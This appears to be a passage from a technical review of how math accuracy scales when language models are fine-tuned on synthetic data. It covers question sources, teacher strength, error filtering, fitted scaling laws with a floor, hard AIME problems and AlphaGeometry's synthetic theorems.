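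Ding and colleagues' comparison suggests that the questions were limiting accuracy. Their teacher model scores 73.1% on MATH. DeepSeekMath-7B reached only 53.8% when fine-tuned on that teacher's answers to MetaMath's reworked GSM8K and MATH problems, but 66.6% when the same teacher answered ScaleQuest's questions. The student could therefore exceed the plateau at around 53%, but a much stronger teacher was not enough to achieve this with MetaMath's questions.

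Zeng and colleagues also tested difficulty by having GPT-4 pick out about 360,000 hard problems from their data. Compared with training on a random 360,000, training on these raised MATH accuracy by 7.3 points for LLaMA-2 7B, but by only 0.5 for Mistral-7B and 0.8 for DeepSeekMath-7B. Harder problems helped, as in DART-Math, but the gain for LLaMA-2 is so much larger than the other two that its size is hard to trust.

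### Correct solutions and strong teachers

The hard problems in that test came from a larger experiment on correctness. To filter out incorrect Skywork-Math solutions, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B to judge whether a solution was right and kept about a million that passed. They estimate that this raised the share of correct solutions from 50% to 80%, and they expected training on the filtered set to give accuracy between that from a random million solutions and that from a random 1.5 million. On MATH, accuracy was lower than with the random million, by 1.4 points for LLaMA-2 and 1.5 for Mistral.

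They attribute this to the verifier mostly passing easier problems, which made the data more correct but less difficult. The GSM8K results partly support this explanation. With the verified data, LLaMA-2 scored 2.4 points higher on GSM8K, as one would expect from an easier training set, but Mistral scored 0.5 points lower.

Toshniwal and colleagues tested the effect of errors more directly. They first used Llama 3.1 405B as a judge, and separately a reward model (a model trained to score answers), to remove solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. This removed 6% to 12% of a 128,000-example set, and accuracy stayed between 43.0% and 43.8%, compared with 43.6% without filtering. Because the filters made mistakes, they then introduced bad solutions on purpose. With at least 256,000 examples, replacing up to 20% of the solutions with wrong ones did little or no harm. When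 the bad examples paired correct solutions with unrelated questions, even 40% was tolerable.

If bad solutions added nothing but did no harm, a training set with 20% bad solutions would be about a third of a doubling smaller in effect. At a slope of three or four points per doubling, that would lower accuracy by only about one point. The results suggest that a moderate number of errors wastes some of the data without teaching the student model much that is wrong.

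The choice of teacher mattered more. Toshniwal and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 405B solve the same questions, kept only solutions with correct final answers, and matched the number of solutions to each question. The 8B student scored 30.1% when trained on the 8B model's solutions and 37.9% when trained on the 405B model's. In the test of unique questions, gaining that much took about four times as many questions. Their preliminary explanation is that the weaker model more often reaches the right answer by wrong reasoning. If so, such errors must be either much more common or more harmful than the errors they added deliberately.

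The style of the solutions also affected accuracy. With the same 405B teacher and about 260,000 examples, solutions averaging 237 tokens gave 44.5% accuracy, while a wordier format averaging 331 tokens gave 40.6%.

### Tests with long reasoning traces

Most of these experiments used the short solutions typical of 2023 and 2024. Guha, Marten and colleagues (*OpenThoughts*, 2025) repeated many of them with long reasoning traces, in over 1,000 experiments that led to the OpenThoughts3 dataset. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples each time and averaged its accuracy over three math benchmarks.

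The source of the questions again made a large difference. Fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's answers to questions from 21 math sources gave average accuracies from 38.6% to 58.8%, depending on the source. Small sources had to repeat questions to reach 31,600, which may explain some of the gap. The synthetic questions from OpenMathInstruct-2 gave the highest accuracy, just ahead of NuminaMath's human-written ones at 58.5%. Combining more than two sources lowered accuracy because the additional sources had weaker questions.

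Choosing harder questions helped here too. The best filter for math kept the questions that drew the longest answers from another model, and it beat random selection by about four points. Verifying solutions again did not help. Training on solutions that a GPT model had approved gave 61.4%, compared with 64.8% for a random selection of the same size. Guha and colleagues found no answer filter that helped enough to make up for the examples it removed.

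Results with long traces disagree with older tests on whether it is better to add questions or answers. With long traces, four solutions per math question worked best and 16 came second, ahead of using each question once. At 31,600 examples, 16 solutions per question leaves only about 2,000 different questions. Toshniwal and colleagues found much lower accuracy with so few questions, but they compared 256 solutions per question with 39. The two results could both be right if extra solutions lose their value somewhere between 16 and a few hundred per question, but neither study tested that range with long traces. Another possible explanation is that long traces for the same question differ more from each other than short solutions do, because they include false starts and checks.

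Teacher strength was also a poor predictor of the student's math accuracy. QwQ-32B is weaker overall than DeepSeek-R1, trailing it by 8 to 23 points on several code and science benchmarks, but fine-tuning on its solutions gave a math average of 71.6%, compared with 64.8% for DeepSeek-R1's. Solutions from a third reasoning model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, gave only 49.0%. A teacher has to be good enough, but beyond that, how well the student can learn from its solutions seems to matter more than the teacher's own score.

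Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this fit between teacher and student in *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*. They generated 50,000 math solutions with gpt-oss-120b at a low temperature and another 50,000 at a higher one, which makes the choice of each token more random and the solutions more varied. The varied solutions were harder for the student, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to predict, but training on them led to scores 1.4 points higher on the 2024 AIME and 4.2 points higher on the 2025 AIME than training on the low-temperature solutions.

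Doubling the varied set to 100,000 then added nothing on the 2024 test and 2.8 points on the 2025 one. Yan and colleagues infer that the student's capacity to absorb varied solutions was now limiting its accuracy. That is possible, but each AIME has only 30 problems, so 2.8 points is less than one problem, and a single doubling can't establish a plateau. They got better results by training on the less varied solutions first and then the more varied ones, which suggests that the order of the data had also limited the gains.

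### What "more data" has to mean

Whether a dataset looks saturated depends on what D counts in the log-linear formula. With 100 solutions sampled per problem, LLaMA-7B gained 5.8 points. If D counts every correct solution, the data grew about 54-fold, or 5.8 doublings, so the model gained one point per doubling, which looks like saturation. Counting only distinct solutions raises the gain to 2.4 points per doubling. Yet the same model was still gaining about six points from each doubling of the number of questions.

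For the trend to continue, each doubling of the dataset has to add a comparable number of new questions, and the student must still get enough of them wrong. More solutions to existing questions can substitute for new ones for a while, especially on hard problems, where the first few correct solutions are the most difficult to obtain. Gains run out soonest when the dataset grows by rewording old questions or sampling again from the same model, which are the easiest ways to enlarge it.

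## Where the gains end: fitted laws, hard problems and AlphaGeometry

Researchers can't use the log-linear formula to find where accuracy levels off, so they have fitted curves with a built-in limit and examined which errors remain as the data grow.

### A formula with a floor

The main candidate for fine-tuning is the rectified scaling law:

L(D) = B / (D_l + D^β) + E

Here L(D) is the error rate after fine-tuning on D tokens. E is the floor, the error that remains however much data the student is trained on. The fraction is the error that more data can remove, and the exponent β determines how quickly it shrinks. D_l, the "pre-learned data size", represents what the model already learned about the task in pretraining. Without D_l, the formula would give infinite error at D = 0 instead of B/D_l + E.

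For example, if D is measured in billions of tokens and B = 40, D_l = 1, β = 0.5 and E = 16, the error starts at 56%. It falls to 36% after one billion tokens, 26% after nine billion, 20% after 81 billion and 18% after 361 billion, and it never goes below 16%.

The law comes from *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law* (2024), a study of 30 models fine-tuned on three language datasets, with 200 to 1.6 million examples. An ordinary power law, which lacks D_l, did not fit the results. Plotted against log D, the rectified law is exactly a logistic curve that falls from the starting error to the floor, so it too can look straight in the middle.

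### Forecasting beyond the data

Qin and colleagues applied the law to SynthLLM, their method for generating questions from web documents. They fine-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 100,000 to 7.4 million examples, the largest set containing 4.5 billion tokens. They report that curves fitted on smaller sets accurately predicted the two larger models' MATH scores at 7.4 million examples, which were 60.0% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 71.3% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

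This was a fairly easy test, because the next-largest set had 3.2 million examples and the forecast extended only 1.2 doublings beyond it. The four constants were also estimated from at most six smaller sets.

Qin and colleagues then extended the curves to four trillion tokens and concluded that gains start to diminish after about 300 billion. The table combines their last two measurements with these projections. Gains are in points per doubling since the previous row.

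| Training data | 3B accuracy | 3B gain | 8B accuracy | 8B gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 million examples (measured) | 54.3 | – | 66.1 | – |
| 7.4 million examples, 4.5 billion tokens (measured) | 60.0 | 4.7 | 71.3 | 4.3 |
| 10 billion tokens (projected) | 64.6 | 4.0 | 73.2 | 1.6 |
| 50 billion | 74.7 | 4.3 | 78.6 | 2.3 |
| 300 billion | 80.9 | 2.4 | 81.6 | 1.2 |
| 1 trillion | 83.1 | 1.3 | 82.6 | 0.6 |
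| 4 trillion | 84.4 | 0.7 | 83.2 | 0.3 |

Both models were still gaining more than four points per doubling at the last measurement. In the projections, the 8B model's gain drops to 1.6 points and then rises to 2.3, probably because the fitted curve runs below the measured score. Working backward from the projections puts the curves at about 58% and 69% at 4.5 billion tokens, roughly two points below each model's measured score.

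300 billion tokens is about 490 million examples, or 67 times the largest dataset. It isn't a clear turning point, since the projected gains for the 8B model are already small well before it. The 3B model is also projected to overtake the 8B model at one trillion tokens, which is hard to believe of two models from the same family trained on the same data. More likely, the measurements are too far from the floors to determine them.

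Even if the curves are right, they describe only one training recipe. They level off at about 84% to 86%, but a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the long solutions in OpenThoughts3 reached 90% on the 500-problem version of MATH.

Other fits have the same weakness. *Ladder Up, Memory Down* (Zheng, Cerisara and colleagues, 2025) fitted a law with a floor to the test loss of Qwen models fine-tuned on 100,000 to 500,000 math examples. For one method on a 7-billion-parameter model, the 95% interval for the exponent ran from 0.10 to 0.48. Halving the remaining distance to the floor would take about a thousand times as much training compute if the exponent were 0.10, but about four times as much if it were 0.48.

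A good fit also does not show that a floor is near. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted a log-linear curve and a bounded one, which is the rectified law in different notation, to the first 200 steps of two RL runs. Over those steps the two curves were often nearly indistinguishable. When they continued training to almost twice the compute, the run on math problems stayed closer to the log-linear curve, while the run that also included coding problems leveled off and followed the bounded curve more closely. These runs used RL rather than SFT, but the choice between the two formulas is the same.

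### Does the student learn to solve new problems?

If more data only make a student model more reliable on problems it can already sometimes solve, the problems it never solves limit how high its accuracy can go. Li and colleagues tested this for Xwin-Math by sampling 256 solutions to each problem. After fine-tuning on 7,500 examples, LLaMA-2 7B solved 7.9% of MATH problems in one attempt but 72.0% at least once in 256 attempts (its pass@256). On GSM8K, the two scores were 49.5% and 97.7%.

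As the data grew, pass@256 barely changed while single-attempt accuracy rose steeply. Li and colleagues conclude that the extra data mainly improved reliability. The GSM8K result is weak evidence for this, because a score of 97.7% has little room to rise. The MATH result is more informative, and it also suggests that the 40.6% accuracy they reached with 480,000 examples was still far from the limit.

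However, a guess that is right 1% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. Many MATH answers are small whole numbers, like the seven pairs of marbles, so some of the 72% may reflect lucky guesses rather than real solutions. Cheng and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues showing that such comparisons can change when researchers judge the reasoning as well as the final answer.

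Li and colleagues also estimated how reliable each step of a solution was. If a GSM8K problem takes s steps and each succeeds independently with the same probability, then

accuracy = (step accuracy)^s

The table applies this formula to their estimates of step accuracy.

| Training examples | Estimated step accuracy | Accuracy on 4 steps | Accuracy on 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,500 | 78.9% | 38.8% | 15.0% |
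| 120,000 | 89.7% | 64.7% | 41.9% |
| 960,000 | 94.2% | 78.7% | 62.0% |

For four-step problems, the gain per doubling falls from 6.5 points between the first two rows to 4.7 between the last two, while for eight-step problems it stays at 6.7. Accuracy on a benchmark of short problems can therefore start to level off while accuracy on longer problems is still rising as fast as before.

The error rate per step falls from 21.1% to 10.3% and then to 5.8%, a decrease of 16% to 17% per doubling of the dataset in both intervals. Three dataset sizes are too few to rule out a floor on the error rate, but they show no sign of one.

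When Li and colleagues fitted the formula to shorter problems, it predicted much higher accuracy on the longest ones than the model achieved. They suspected that the training data contained too few long solutions, and increasing the share of these solutions raised average accuracy by 1.7 points without hurting performance on short problems. Calculation errors declined faster than reasoning errors, such as overlooking a condition, so the remaining errors may be harder to remove.

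### A plateau on hard AIME problems

In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for a limit on harder problems. They sorted the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME into four levels by how well existing models solved them, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on up to 20,000 long solutions by DeepSeek-R1. For larger datasets, they tested OpenThinker and OpenThinker2, public models that other researchers had fine-tuned from the same base. The table gives average accuracy over at least eight attempts per problem and omits the four easy problems.

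| Model or number of SFT examples | Medium (10 problems) | Hard (12) | Extremely hard (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 13.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 1,000 | 93.4 | 28.4 | 0.8 |
| 5,000 | 91.3 | 47.9 | 0.0 |
| 20,000 | 93.8 | 49.0 | 0.0 |
| About 114,000 (OpenThinker) | 95.0 | 47.9 | 0.0 |
| About 1 million (OpenThinker2) | 97.5 | 64.6 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 98.8 | 78.1 | 9.4 |

A thousand examples were enough for the medium problems. On the hard ones, Sun and colleagues say accuracy rises logarithmically and levels off at about 65%. But 65% is the score of the model trained on the most data, so there is no result from a larger dataset to show that accuracy had stopped rising. Accuracy had already stalled near 50% between 5,000 and 114,000 examples, yet the million-example model scored almost 17 points higher, so that stall was not the limit. These comparisons are rough because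 there are only 12 hard problems, each worth 8.3 points, and the public models' data may differ in more than quantity.

It is unclear whether SFT alone has since passed 65% on the hard problems, because later reports usually give only overall AIME scores. A model that solved every easy and medium problem but none of the extremely hard ones would have to score about 73% overall to have passed 65% on the hard ones. OpenThinker2 scored 71.7% overall, slightly below that. QwQ-32B, which was trained with RL, reached 70.8% on the hard problems, so 65% is not a limit for models of this size in general.

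The results also support Li and colleagues' view that reliability is the main thing to improve. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned groups of four models on 1,000 examples each, using a different area of math or a mixture for each group. In 32 attempts per problem, each group solved 80% to 90% of the AIME problems at least once, but average accuracy was 51% to 59%. Lucky guesses are less likely here than on MATH because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

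The extremely hard problems are better evidence of a limit. More data did not help with them, and R1 rarely solved them either. On a problem about coloring the corners of an octagon, R1 kept trying a complicated counting method when going through the cases would have worked. The fine-tuned models also tended to copy R1's approach. On medium problems, a GPT model rated about half of their solutions "almost identical" in strategy to R1's and the other half "mostly similar".

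### The teacher as a ceiling

Ding and colleagues compared students trained on their ScaleQuest data with students trained on DART-Math, whose teacher was much weaker. The table shows the students' accuracy on MATH, which bears on whether a student can surpass the teacher it imitates.

| Student | DART-Math (teacher: 52.4) | ScaleQuest (teacher: 73.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.5 | 62.9 |
| Llama3-8B | 46.6 | 64.4 |
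| DeepSeekMath-7B | 53.6 | 66.6 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 58.8 | 73.4 |

The two general-purpose students stayed 6 to 10 points below their teachers. The two students with more math in their pretraining did better. Qwen2-Math-7B beat the DART-Math teacher by more than six points, so the teacher's score is not a strict ceiling.

One reason is that the training solutions are better than the teacher's typical attempt. DART-Math kept only solutions with correct answers, and ScaleQuest kept whichever of five solutions a reward model scored highest. Another reason is pretraining, which probably explains much of Qwen2-Math-7B's lead over the DART-Math teacher.

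All four student models scored 13 to 18 points higher with ScaleQuest, partly because of its questions, but the best of them only matched its teacher model.

In SynthLLM, Qin and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a much larger model than any of the students, to write the answers, and they did not verify them. If the teacher always gets a certain kind of problem wrong, generating more data will never give the student a correct solution to imitate. Part of the floor in their fitted curves may therefore come from the teacher's mistakes.

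### AlphaGeometry: learning from a deduction engine

AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system for olympiad geometry, avoids this problem by having no model as its teacher. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, generated its training data with a symbolic deduction engine, a conventional program that applies fixed rules of geometry and algebra. The process has four steps:

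1. A program constructs a random figure from points, lines and circles.
2. The engine deduces every fact about the figure that its rules can reach.
3. For each fact, the program traces the deductions backward to find a minimal set of assumptions and steps that prove it. These become a theorem and its proof.
4. If the proof uses points that the theorem doesn't need to mention, the program moves them from the assumptions into the proof.

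The last step produces the most valuable examples. Suppose a figure contains a triangle with AB = AC and the midpoint D of BC. The engine can use D to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The theorem doesn't mention D, so adding D becomes a step in the proof. The model learns from such examples to add helpful points, which the engine can't do.

This process ran on 100,000 processors for three days and produced about 500 million proofs, or 100 million after Trinh and colleagues removed duplicates. Every proof follows from the engine's rules, so none needs a separate check. About nine million include added points.

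The engine first tries to solve a new problem alone. If it fails, a language model suggests a point to add and the engine tries again. A bad suggestion wastes time but can't lead to a false proof, as long as the engine works correctly. On 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the engine alone solved 14 and the full system solved 25.

With only 20% of the training data, the system still solved 21 problems. The first 20 million theorems added seven solved problems, and the other 80 million added four. The last four problems amount to a gain of about 5.7 percentage points per doubling over 2.3 doublings, but this rate is imprecise because each problem is worth 3.3 points. Reducing the number of candidate constructions considered at a time from 512 to 8 also lowered the score to 21, so more search can make up for less data.

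Later work makes it harder to credit the training data. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, solved 21 of the same problems with classical symbolic methods and no language model. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reports that adding points at random can solve 25, and choosing them with hand-written rules solves 28. Because random choices do this well, these problems are a poor measure of how much a model has learned from 100 million theorems.

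In *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) trained the new system on about 300 million theorems. They generated these from figures up to twice as large as the original AlphaGeometry's, and raised the share of proofs with added points from 9% to 50%. They also made the engine about 300 times faster, extended the formal language to cover more problems, and ran several searches that shared proven facts. AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of 50 IMO problems, while the original solved 27.

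So much changed at once that the contribution of the additional data can't be separated from the rest. The new engine alone solved 16 problems, and adding one of the new language models already raised that to 27 after only about 200 million tokens of training.

AlphaGeometry's curve also differs from the SFT curves because its 151-million-parameter language model was not pretrained on ordinary text. The model started from random weights and learned everything, including the formal language, from synthetic theorems. In the rectified law, this corresponds to a D_l of zero. For AlphaGeometry 2, Chervonyi and colleagues trained some models from scratch and fine-tuned others from Gemini models that already specialized in math. The two kinds learned slightly different skills, and combining them solved more problems.
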